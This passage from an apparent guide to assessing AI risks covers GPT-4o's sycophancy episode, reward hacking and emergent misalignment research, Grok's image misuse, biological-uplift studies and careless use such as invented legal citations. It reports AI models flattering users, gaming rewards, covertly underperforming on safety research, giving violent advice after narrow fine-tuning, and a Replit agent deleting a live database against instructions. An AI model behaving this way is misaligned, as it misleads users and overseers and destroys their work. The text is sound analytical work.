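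The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial by itself. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how this can happen without a fault in any one signal. Suppose a frank reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If ratings make up 20 per cent of the total reward, the frank reply wins:

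Frank: 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.74

Flattering: 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.66

If ratings make up 40 per cent of the total, the flattering reply wins by 0.72 to 0.68. Training makes frank replies more common when ratings make up less than a third of the total, and flattering ones more common when they make up more. A developer who tests several small increases separately might cross that threshold only when the increases are combined.

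The update passed OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but nobody had asked the testers to look for it, and the launch checks didn't test for it. OpenAI chose to rely on the good test and trial results despite the testers' unease.

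OpenAI began releasing the GPT‑4o update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. The model flattered people, validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, and OpenAI acknowledged risks to users' mental health. Staff changed the system prompt late on Sunday night to reduce the damage, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode, said that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

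The user trial was weak evidence because it measured success by thumbs-up ratings, preferences between replies and usage. If training on users' approval had made the model more flattering, a trial that also measured approval would count the flattery as an improvement. OpenAI's standard tests and safety checks didn't depend on users' approval, but none of them measured sycophancy, so the only sign of the problem was the expert testers' unease. A reviewer should therefore ask whether a provider tests specifically for sycophancy, and whether that test uses a different measure from the one used in training.

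OpenAI's account is unusually detailed, but it comes from the company itself. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and gives no figures for how much each change contributed. It doesn't report retraining the model without the thumbs-up signal to see whether the flattery disappeared. Outsiders can easily ask about some of its remedies. The company said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and let behavioural problems, such as deception or unreliability, block a launch even when user trials look good.

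### High scores for the wrong thing

Reward hacking means earning a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. For example, a programming model rewarded for passing tests might learn to special-case the tests instead of fixing the program. GovTech's customer service agent does the same when it refunds every complaint to raise its resolution rate. Flattery that earns a thumbs-up is also reward hacking if the rating was meant to measure whether the reply helped.

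Proving that the reward caused a particular behaviour is often hard. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) tested whether it could explain invented references. An answer with references looks well supported, and a rater who doesn't look them up can't tell real ones from fakes. Naboulsi put 900 questions about law, science and medicine to twelve versions of open models at different stages of training. Fabrication rose from 4.8 per cent in base models to 56.7 per cent after post-training. Asking for citations made post-trained models fabricate far more, but didn't have that effect on the three base models in the original set. Asking for a longer answer had a smaller effect, so length alone doesn't explain the increase.

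Naboulsi also trained a simple scoring model on surface features, such as the number of citations, without information about whether the cited works existed. The model scored the post-trained answers higher 86 per cent of the time, mostly because they cited more, and a careless rater would presumably do the same.

However, Naboulsi had predicted before the experiment that fabrication would rise most where it was most tempting, and it didn't. Instruction-following could explain the other results, because a model that has learned to follow instructions will supply references on request even when it has no real ones to give. Naboulsi answers the question in the title with "possibly, but not proven". That caution is right, because the study compared existing models and never varied the reward.

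Some reward hacking may go beyond single tricks. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark and colleagues, July 2026) found that reinforcement learning can teach models to please their grader over their users or developers. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, November 2026) reported that an OpenAI model did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it.

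### Bad habits that spread

Training a model on a narrow fault can make it behave harmfully in unrelated areas, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick cash and advocated the eradication of humanity. Models trained on matched, harmless data did not change in this way.

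Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced emergent misalignment with bad advice in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with 6,000 questions in each. Training on any one of the eight fields made the model broadly misaligned, while training on correct answers to the same questions did not. After training on bad car advice, the model answered a request for ten ways to make money quickly with suggestions such as robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than absurd advice, which is worrying because subtle errors are harder to spot in a training set.

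Reinforcement learning had the same effect. Wang and colleagues rewarded o3-mini, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, for giving wrong answers. The model learned from a score alone, without bad examples to copy. It became more misaligned as training went on, and in its written reasoning it sometimes mentioned playing a different character, such as a "bad boy persona".

To explain this, the researchers examined GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, which separates a model's internal activity into features that each respond to a certain kind of text. From 2.1 million features, they selected 1,000 that had become more active after bad fine-tuning, then strengthened or weakened each one to find the ten that affected misbehaviour most. The strongest of these responds to quotations from morally dubious characters in the pre-training data, and the researchers named it the "toxic persona"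 feature. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model misbehave, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models made them behave better.

One explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character in pre-training, including villains and people who give sarcastic advice. Fine-tuning on bad answers could teach the model each answer separately, but it can also strengthen a character who would give all of them. That character's other habits then appear in unrelated conversations.

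The same group found that broad misbehaviour appeared once 25 per cent of the health data, or 75 per cent of the code, was wrong. The toxic persona feature became more active when only 5 per cent of the data was wrong, at which point ordinary tests still detected no misbehaviour. The damage seemed easy to repair, since the misaligned GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers after fine-tuning on just 120 examples of secure code.

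In experiments by Wang and colleagues, cheating in training has so far had milder effects than plainly bad advice. Models trained to cheat on real programming problems scored zero on the main test of misalignment, but showed more deception and more attempts to undermine oversight on more specific tests. Naboulsi describes a 2026 experiment in which Qi and colleagues went further, using reinforcement learning to train a model on 80 tasks chosen because a model could cheat at them. The model misbehaved far outside those tasks, yet on many standard tests it scored as well behaved as before.

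### How solid is the effect?

Papers from 2026 agree that narrow training can have broad effects but disagree about how large, how uniform and how reversible they are.

Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, from deception to help with dangerous weapons. They left out test questions from the same field as the training data. For each behaviour, they calculated how much of the remaining room for deterioration the model had used up:

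(rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A behaviour that rose from 50 to 70 per cent of answers would score 0.4. On average, Ministral-3-14B scored 0.565 and Qwen3.8-27B scored 0.001, so data that greatly changes one model can have almost no effect on another. Size doesn't explain the difference. Ministral also became less capable, so some of its bad answers may simply have been mistakes. Qwen's unusual architecture may have limited how much of the model the fine-tuning method could change.

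The usual way of measuring the effect also misses many differences in behaviour. Most papers put Betley and colleagues' questions to a model and report a single rate of bad answers. Domingues and colleagues found 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on eight of those questions. In 68 per cent of the pairs, at least one behaviour differed by more than 0.20 on their scale. The eight models trained on the insecure code data, which started this line of research, had an average rate of zero on those questions, but the training increased discrimination by 0.18. Each model was trained only once per dataset, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

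Part of the effect may have little to do with bad content. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on answers to chemistry questions from a public forum. The most downvoted answers made the models misbehave, but so did the most upvoted ones, to a lesser degree. Good chemistry answers give a model little reason to adopt a villainous persona, so Zhang and colleagues consider whether further training partly overwrites a model's earlier safety training, letting it drift back towards how it behaved after pre-training. They found some support for this. Questions on which the pre-trained model did badly also tended to go worse after fine-tuning, but the correlation was only about 0.3.

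The quick repair is the least certain of OpenAI's findings. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a smaller open model on bad financial advice, then good advice, then bad advice again. At first, 40 good examples seemed to repair the model and even protect it against the second round of bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the quick repair largely disappeared and bad advice could corrupt the model again. They tested one model and mostly one subject, so this doesn't refute the result for GPT-4o, but it is a good reason not to rely on a brief repair.

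Several groups have reproduced the basic finding, and none of this undermines it. OpenAI's explanation has the best causal evidence, because changing the features changed the behaviour. But that evidence comes from GPT-4o, and it doesn't explain why some models resist or why good answers can do harm. Domingues and colleagues note that researchers have tested the competing explanations on different models and data, so nobody can yet say which of them are right.

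Even while the dispute is unsettled, a company that fine-tunes a model should ask it the same wide range of questions before and after, including many unrelated to the job it is being trained for. Comparing it with a second version, trained on harmless answers of similar length, would show how much of any change comes from the content of the training answers.

### The retailer's insistent customers

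The retailer's provider presumably trained its model partly on people's ratings of replies. A rater of a conversation about a lost parcel usually can't see the delivery record. "I'm sorry, I've refunded you" reads better than a request for evidence, and the rater doesn't pay for the refund. A model that learned from such ratings would tend to grant refund claims, especially when the customer insists.

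None of the papers tested refunds, so the employee has to check. The employee disconnects the payment tool, takes 200 old claims that the delivery records contradict, and writes two versions of each, one polite and one with three angry follow-ups. Both versions contain the same facts, so any extra refunds in the angry version come from the model yielding to pressure. The employee repeats the test whenever the provider updates the model, because OpenAI's update changed ChatGPT's behaviour over two days without advance notice.

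The retailer can also make it easier for the assistant to decline to decide a claim. If a wrong decision costs the retailer nine times as much as a right one is worth, the exam arithmetic applies: the assistant should decide only when it is more than 90 per cent likely to be right, and pass everything else to staff. The retailer can put this rule in the prompt. But the four models in Kalai and colleagues' experiment answered too often even when told the penalty, so ordinary software should also send any claim that contradicts the delivery record to staff.

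The employee writes "grants claims to please the customer" on the list and, for the first time, puts the provider's name beside it. The employee adds the retailer's name second, because the retailer must not make the habit worse by fine-tuning the model on customer satisfaction scores.

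## Estimating deliberate misuse

The retailer's losses from the assistant's tendency to please will depend partly on how many customers try to exploit it. Deliberate misuse is harder to estimate than a model's error rate because people who misuse a system hide what they are doing and change their methods when something stops working. More people also try it when they hear that misuse is easy.

### Motives, alternatives and obstacles

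Estimating deliberate misuse requires knowing who would want to misuse the system, what they could already do without it, what more they could do with it, and what obstacles they face.

The people who want to misuse a system include criminals, people who are bored or hold a grudge, and some customers who would never forge a receipt but will tell a small lie to a machine. A reviewer who pictures only a skilled attacker will plan for a few serious attempts and may overlook thousands of casual ones.

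Most of these people have alternatives, such as search engines, photo editors, hired help or another company's model. A dishonest customer could always tell a human employee that a parcel never came, so the retailer's assistant gives them no new skill. It does let them work faster, since it answers in seconds and they can try five versions of a story in one evening. It also lets them work at a larger scale, because no employee is there to notice that 20 addresses have sent the same story.

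Some obstacles to misuse are part of the AI system, such as refusals, filters and account bans. Others are outside it. For example, a thief needs somewhere to send the money, and someone who wants to make a weapon needs materials and practical skill. The system may do nothing to remove these outside obstacles, so a frightening answer from it is weak evidence that serious harm will result.

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond that of existing tools. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out a framework for assessing it in models with published weights. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the six steps. An assessor specifies the threat, analyses the existing risk, analyses the existing defences, presents evidence of the risk the model adds, assesses how hard that added risk would be to defend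 against, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues found too little research to say how much open models added to threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. They also found that studies often disagreed because the studies covered different steps and made different assumptions.

The same idea works for any system, and a simple product makes it easier to apply:

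risk of misuse = attempts × share that succeed × harm per success

The expected harm from misuse is the number of attempts, times the share that succeed, times the average harm from each success. A system's marginal risk is the difference between this product with the system and without it. A system that makes misuse easier to try mostly raises the number of attempts, while one that teaches a rare skill mostly raises the share that succeed. A system that publishes its output can raise the harm from each success.

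If a provider compares each new model only with last year's models, every increase in risk can look small while the total grows large. An assessor should therefore also keep one fixed baseline, such as what people could do with a search engine before chatbots existed. Assessors can use marginal risk to decide whether to deploy a system, but not how much money to set aside, because the retailer has to pay for every successful fraud, including those that would have happened anyway.

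### Reported misuse

*Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024) analysed about 200 incidents reported between January 2023 and March 2024. Most involved little technical skill. People used features available to anyone, often to imitate a real person or fabricate evidence, and few attacked the AI systems themselves.

Such misuse has continued alongside more sophisticated misuse. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its programming tool, Claude Code, to target about 30 organisations. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work and people stepped in for a handful of decisions. The attackers got into only a few of their targets, and the model's reports sometimes included passwords that did not work. Skilled hackers could have attacked those organisations without AI, so it probably mainly added speed and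 scale.

Companies' threat reports contain details that nobody else has, but they cover only what a company detected and chose to disclose. A rise in reported cases could mean more misuse, better detection or a greater willingness to publish. The reports largely omit misuse of open-weight models, because the provider cannot see it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats the use of AI for scams, blackmail and non-consensual sexual images as well documented, but notes that systematic data on how common and severe these harms are is limited. It also reports that criminals and state-linked groups use general-purpose AI in cyberattacks, but does not conclude whether attackers or defenders will gain more.

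Fraud shows why the data on deliberate misuse is so poor. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (December 2026) described millions of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, which users in the EU had seen billions of times. Some used AI-generated or manipulated content in which public figures seemed to recommend an investment, but the Commission did not say how many. Even with that number, an assessor would have to guess how many of the scammers would have used a stolen photograph and a made-up quotation without AI.

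### Grok's image editor

One case of mass misuse produced much better data because Grok posted its output publicly. In late December 2025 and early January 2026, X users had it turn photographs of real women and children into sexualised images.

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigated X Corp. and X.AI under Canada's privacy law, and its report, *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), gives the fullest account of how this became possible. People could use Grok privately inside X or through a separate app and website. They could also tag the @Grok account, which posted the image in the public thread.

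| Date | Change or event |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | @Grok starts to generate images from text |
| About April 2025 | @Grok starts to edit images as well |
| July 2025 | A new model, Grok Imagine, preserves the faces in edited photos better |
| December 23–24, 2025 | An "Edit Image" button appears on images on X, including other users' images |
| December 28, 2025 | X and xAI learn of the sexualised images and begin to investigate |
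| December 31, 2025 | Musk shares a Grok image of himself in a bikini |
| January 8, 2026 | Only paying users can generate images through @Grok, and xAI blocks requests to it for sexualised images of real people |
| January 14, 2026 | xAI extends the block to Grok inside X and to the separate app and website |

Grok had limits before December. xAI's terms prohibited pornographic depictions of real people and the sexualisation of children. Filters checked requests and outputs for certain words, such as "child", and compared images with databases of known abuse material. Users got around the filters with harmless-looking words such as "paint" and "floss". Comparison with known images also cannot detect newly generated ones.

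Virginia's attorney general blames Grok's instructions as well. According to OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026), the state's lawsuit alleges that the chatbot's published system prompt told it to "assume good intent" and stated that words such as "teenage" or "girl" do not necessarily mean someone is underage. No court has ruled on these claims.

### How many images

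Two groups independently estimated the number of sexualised images. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) used data that an analytics company had collected for the New York Times. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between December 31 and January 8. The reporters ran 525,000 of them through two AI models, one to find images of women and the other to identify which of those were sexual, and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41 per cent of the images Grok posted, or about 1.8 million, were sexualised.

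The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, drew a random sample of 20,000 images from a slightly longer period, December 29 to January 8. It counted images of men and children as well as women. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces its figures, which include 12,995 sexualised images in the sample and a total of 4.6 million images on X:

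12,995 ÷ 20,000 × 4.6 million ≈ 3.0 million

The sample also contained 101 sexualised images of children:

101 ÷ 20,000 × 4.6 million ≈ 23,000

The larger figure has very little sampling error, but the figure for children is based on a count of only 101, so chance alone could put it anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) writes of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, which treats an estimate as a minimum and a campaign group's category as a legal one.

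The choice of definition affects these estimates more than chance does. The Center counted people in underwear or swimwear as sexualised, so it would presumably include Musk's picture of himself in a bikini. Neither group could tell which of the people shown had consented. However, both counted only what Grok posted publicly on X, and xAI told the Canadian investigators that it had no reliable way to count harmful images made through its separate app and website. The true number of abusive images could therefore be lower or higher than either estimate, but it is very hard to interpret the data as showing a small problem.

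For comparison, Conger and colleagues cite research on Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual images of real people, which hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. Counts of videos and images aren't directly comparable, but tools for undressing people in photos clearly existed before Grok. Grok made such images free and quick to produce and showed them to a very large audience, often in a reply to the victim's own post.

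### What the default settings did

The enormous publicity from Musk's post on December 31 probably explains more of the surge in Grok's images than the new button does. Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before the post and about 14 times as many in the nine days starting that day. The button had already been available for most of the earlier period. It also sent users to Grok's separate website, while the images in the count came from the @Grok account.

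Publicity had this effect because, by default, xAI let anyone edit a photo of anyone else for free, and @Grok published the result automatically. Sexualised images were also common from early on. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) analysed more than 20,000 images from December 25 to January 1 and found people in minimal attire in 53 per cent of them, although the last two days of that period fall within the surge.

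xAI then changed the settings. Conger and colleagues report that the number of images fell significantly after the limit to paying users on January 8. By January 13–14, the share of AI Forensics' sampled images that showed people in minimal attire was close to 10 per cent. xAI had introduced the payment rule and the block on the same day, and public anger and account suspensions may also have put people off, so nobody can say how much each contributed. But the people who wanted these images presumably still wanted them a week later. Far fewer got them from @Grok, which suggests that the product's settings had determined the amount of misuse more than the number of ill-intentioned users had.

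xAI's own risk assessment had missed this. It recognised that someone could use the model to make images for sexual exploitation or blackmail. The remedy was to limit how much people could do without logging in, so that a bad actor's requests would be tied to an account that xAI could ban. That is a sensible measure against a few persistent offenders. It is a poor one against a crowd, and the assessment did not consider that large numbers of users might make such images. It rated the occasional sexualised deepfake as a "low" risk. xAI also saw no need to assess @Grok separately, because the account processed no new kinds of data. The Canadian investigators disagreed, since an image in a public thread does more harm than one on a private screen. In terms of the formula, xAI had underestimated both the number of attempts and the harm per success.

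Misuse continued after the restrictions. Conger and colleagues found in January that Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis on X but still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that in June Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website, while guides to getting round the restrictions circulated openly. X told the Canadian investigators that its measures had roughly halved "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok", but that figure is almost useless without the starting number.

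### What regulators have found

In findings published on June 11, 2026, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada concluded that X and xAI had broken the law by using people's personal information for sexualised deepfakes without valid consent, and for a purpose that a reasonable person would consider inappropriate. The Office rejected the companies' argument that users bear primary responsibility for what they generate, because the companies had built, hosted and offered the tool. It also found their response too slow, since the main technical restrictions came more than ten days after the companies learned of the problem.

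The companies disagreed with the conclusions and refused to suspend Grok Imagine, but promised annual outside audits and regular monitoring. The commissioner considered the matter unresolved because the companies had not shown that their new safeguards worked. The commissioner cannot impose fines in such cases and called for that power when the findings came out.

Neither Britain nor the EU has finished investigating X. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows that the British regulator opened its case on January 12 and narrowed it in October to X's duties on illegal content. It had issued no provisional finding by then. According to Digital Policy Alert, Ofcom decided in February that it had no jurisdiction over xAI, the model's developer, so it is examining only the platform. The European Commission announced a similar case on January 26 in *Commission investigates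 Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), and that case was still open in early December. Vergnolle points out that X had published three annual risk reports under the Act, none of which assessed Grok. The EU has since banned apps made for undressing people in photos.

In the United States, Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies in November 2026 under consumer protection laws. Virginia alleges that limiting the tool to paying users "simply made that generation profitable". In a reply quoted by Rankin (2026) in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, xAI, now called SpaceX Super Intelligence, blamed "bad actors" and said that it had tightened its protections promptly. The Canadian timeline suggests that it acted more slowly.

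### Help with biological weapons

Presumably very few people would try to use biological weapons, but the possible harm is enormous. The main dispute is whether AI makes an attempt more likely to succeed. Studies of this "uplift" usually compare how well two groups do on related tasks, one with internet access and the other with internet access and an AI model.

Early studies found little evidence that language models help people plan biological attacks. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), Mouton, Lucas and Guest of the research organisation RAND had teams plan a hypothetical attack and asked experts to rate how viable the plans were. Teams with a language model did not produce significantly more viable plans than teams without one. In January 2024, OpenAI tested 50 biology experts and 50 students. Accuracy was 0.88 points out of 10 higher with GPT-4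 among experts and 0.25 points higher among students, but neither gain was large enough to be conclusive.

Later studies of written and computer-based work found that AI helped people much more. In May 2025, Anthropic reported a small trial in which people with Claude Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high on a written plan as people with only the internet. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on difficult computer-based biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent, or about three and a half times the original level. The paper describes them as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds. On one programming task, the average score was 0.778 with AI and 0.167 without. Most participants said that the models' safeguards caused them little difficulty.

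Laboratory work gave a different result. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports the largest public randomised trial of its kind, in which 153 novices attempted a series of hands-on tasks. Of those with AI, 5.2 per cent completed the core series, compared with 6.6 per cent of those with only the internet. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

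| Study | Participants | Task | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | Teams of planners | Written plans | No significant gain |
| OpenAI, 2024 | Experts and students | Written answers | Small, inconclusive gain |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Small groups | Written plans | About 2.5 times the score |
| *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* | Novices | Problems at a computer | About 5% to over 17% correct |
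| *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* | 153 novices | Laboratory work | No significant gain |

The age of the model probably explains much of the difference between the 2024 and 2025 results on written plans, though the studies also differed in who took part and how they were scored. It explains less of the gap between the two 2026 papers, which came out in the same month, and the kind of task seems to matter more there. A model can supply an answer to a problem on a screen, but a novice at a laboratory bench also has to carry out the instructions, notice when something looks wrong and try again. AI did not help with every computer task either. On a test that required long written answers about viruses, participants with AI and those without it had statistically similar scores (0.534 and 0.582).

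The results also depend on who takes part, since an expert may already know what the model would say and a novice may not know what to ask. None of these studies recruited people who wanted to cause harm, so they can't show how much longer a determined person would persist.

The laboratory trial comes closest of these studies to the real question, but its results are only partly reassuring. Nine people completed the series, far too few to rule out a moderate effect. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. All five studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and current models are far more capable. The evidence now indicates that AI provides real help with knowledge and planning, but it is unclear how much of that help carries over to the laboratory. Because the potential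 harm is so great, providers have good reason to keep strong safeguards while this is uncertain.

### The retailer's dishonest customers

To estimate refund fraud, the employee takes a random sample of 5,000 emails from last month's 100,000 and compares each claim with the order and delivery records. Ten look like attempts at fraud, which suggests about 200 a month, or one email in 500. Because the sample contains only ten, the true monthly figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 100 to 370.

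The sample also misses lies that the employee cannot detect from the records, such as a false claim that a vase arrived broken. Some of the 200 would have come even if staff still answered the mail. To find out how many, the employee would need to check a similar sample from before the launch.

Because fraud is rare, even a good filter would flag more honest emails than fraudulent ones. Suppose a filter catches 90 per cent of fraudulent emails and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. Each month it would flag 180 fraudulent emails and 998 honest ones. The retailer could reasonably send the flagged emails to staff, but refusing them automatically would be a mistake.

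The employee writes "about 200 of 100,000 emails a month are attempts at fraud" on the list, with the date of the count and the retailer as owner. The number could change quickly, because one popular post saying that the shop's assistant refunds anything would attract people who had never thought of attempting fraud. The employee therefore plans to repeat the count every month and search social media for the shop's name every week.

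## Estimating careless use

The fraud count covers customers who try to deceive the shop. The shop's staff can also lose money or expose customers' details unintentionally, by trusting an AI system too much. Careless use takes four main forms: acting on output without checking it, using a system for a purpose it cannot serve, entering confidential material, and giving an agent more access than its task needs.

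A rough estimate for unchecked output has four factors:

expected harm = outputs acted on × share that are wrong × share of errors nobody catches × harm per error

Tests of the system can supply the second factor. The third depends on the system's users and is hard to estimate because an error they miss usually leaves no trace until it causes trouble.

### Invented citations in court

Courts keep unusually good public records of unchecked AI output, because judges and opposing lawyers look up the cases that a filing cites. In Mata v. Avianca, a personal injury claim against an airline, two lawyers relied on ChatGPT for legal research and cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the court questioned them, they submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also made up. In June 2023 the judge fined them and their firm $5,000. Looking up each decision before filing would have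 prevented this, although the lawyers said their research subscription gave them little access to federal cases.

That case is an early entry in *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database kept by the French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin. He had identified 2,334 cases by late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The database covers decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on material invented by AI, and some in which the court discussed suspected AI use without confirming it.

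The database leaves out every fake citation that no court noticed. Nobody knows how many filings people prepare with AI, so the count can't give an error rate. An entry also doesn't necessarily mean that a lawyer was punished. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, analysed the 2,184 entries listed in October. Of the 1,492 from the United States, 885 concerned people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Only 116 of the lawyer entries recorded a professional sanction.

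Charlotin told Robert that he does not think there are many cases, all things considered, and the numbers seem to be falling. He recorded 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to November 23. He largely credits better models. But some of the decline is probably delay, because he adds many decisions weeks or months after courts issue them. If the quarters refer to the dates of the decisions, the latest figures imply this many cases by May 17:

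Before 2026: 2,334 − 462 − 435 − 376 − 117 = 944

By May 17: 944 + 462 + about 225 (just over half of the second quarter) ≈ 1,630

On May 17 itself, the database listed 1,455 decisions. Charlotin must have added roughly 175 of the earlier decisions after that date, about twice the apparent drop between the first and third quarters.

Errors may also be getting harder to spot. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer whose brief attributed invented quotations to real cases. When told of the problem, he removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate account of the cases in place. Software that checks only whether a case exists would not have flagged the brief.

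Professionals other than lawyers do this too. According to Hale (2026), in *A major KPMG report on AI*, a report on AI by the consultancy KPMG was full of hallucinations. Few consultancy reports have an opponent who is paid to check the references, so the courts' share of known cases is a poor guide to their share of all cases.

### Wrong purposes, leaks and excess access

The most serious documented example of using a system for the wrong purpose is an unproven allegation. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents of a woman with epilepsy have sued OpenAI in California over her death. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure medication that was keeping her alive. A chatbot can explain why doctors reduce such drugs gradually, but it cannot examine a patient or watch for seizures. If the allegation is true,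 a doctor's review of the schedule, or a refusal by ChatGPT to write it, could have prevented her death.

The clearest recent case involving confidential material is a New York federal court's ruling that conversations with chatbots are not privileged, reported in i24NEWS's *Courtroom 'hallucinations'* (2026). Privilege lets clients speak to their lawyers without having to show the other side what they said. A client who types the details of a defence into a chatbot may therefore create evidence for their opponent. Asking the lawyer first would prevent that. A company can also give staff an approved service whose provider agrees not to keep or train on what they enter, though that agreement alone would not make the conversations privileged.

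Giving an AI system more access than it needs is the kind of careless use that does damage fastest. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, reported that a programming agent made by Replit had deleted his live database after he had told it to make no changes. The agent was still developing the software and could have worked on a copy. Lemkin eventually recovered the data. Replit said it would separate development databases from live ones, which would have prevented the loss whatever the agent did.

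Other users have had experiences like Lemkin's. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling people's files. In 105 of these reports, the way users reviewed the agent's actions contributed to the problem. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, known as "YOLO mode". In 31, the agent did ask, but the request was uninformative (some reports involved both). For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

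### Why people accept wrong advice

Automation bias is the habit of accepting a machine's suggestion despite contrary evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that this bias can lead people to act on bad advice and to overlook problems that the system did not flag. The strength of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether people have to account for their decisions.

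Shaw and Nave, of the Wharton School, measured careless use with seven puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. Some participants worked alone, while others could consult ChatGPT, which the researchers had secretly set to give, at random, either the right answer or the obvious wrong one, with a short explanation. When participants consulted it, their accuracy was 25 percentage points above that of people working alone if it was right and 15 points below if it was wrong, according to Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026). Access to the chatbot also made people more confident, even though about half its answers were wrong.

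Those two figures also show why deferring to AI can be sensible. If the chatbot is right with probability p, consulting it raises accuracy on average when:

25p > 15(1 − p), so p > 0.375

A chatbot that is right more than 37.5 per cent of the time would therefore have improved the average score on these puzzles. Most current systems are right far more often than that on most questions, so a person who accepts every answer will usually do better than one who ignores the system. Accepting every answer is dangerous when a single error does much more harm than a wrong answer to a puzzle.

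Flawed AI advice can mislead experts too. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in which 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult advice from GPT-4o. Half were offered unaltered advice, and the rest were offered advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Reviewers who did not know which group a doctor was in gave the reasoning an average score of 84.9 per cent in the first group and 73.3 per cent in the second, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the three error-free cases were unaffected, the gap on the flawed ones must have been about twice as large. Only about 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the effect on those who did was probably larger still.

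AI advice also makes people less willing to admit that they don't know. In five experiments with 3,132 people, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. They chose questions that their AI model almost always got wrong. In the experiment that measured confidence, these were the results when no money was at stake:

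| | Without AI | With AI available |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 28% | 10% |
| Declined to answer | 17% | 1% |
| Average confidence, out of 100 | 30 | 76 |

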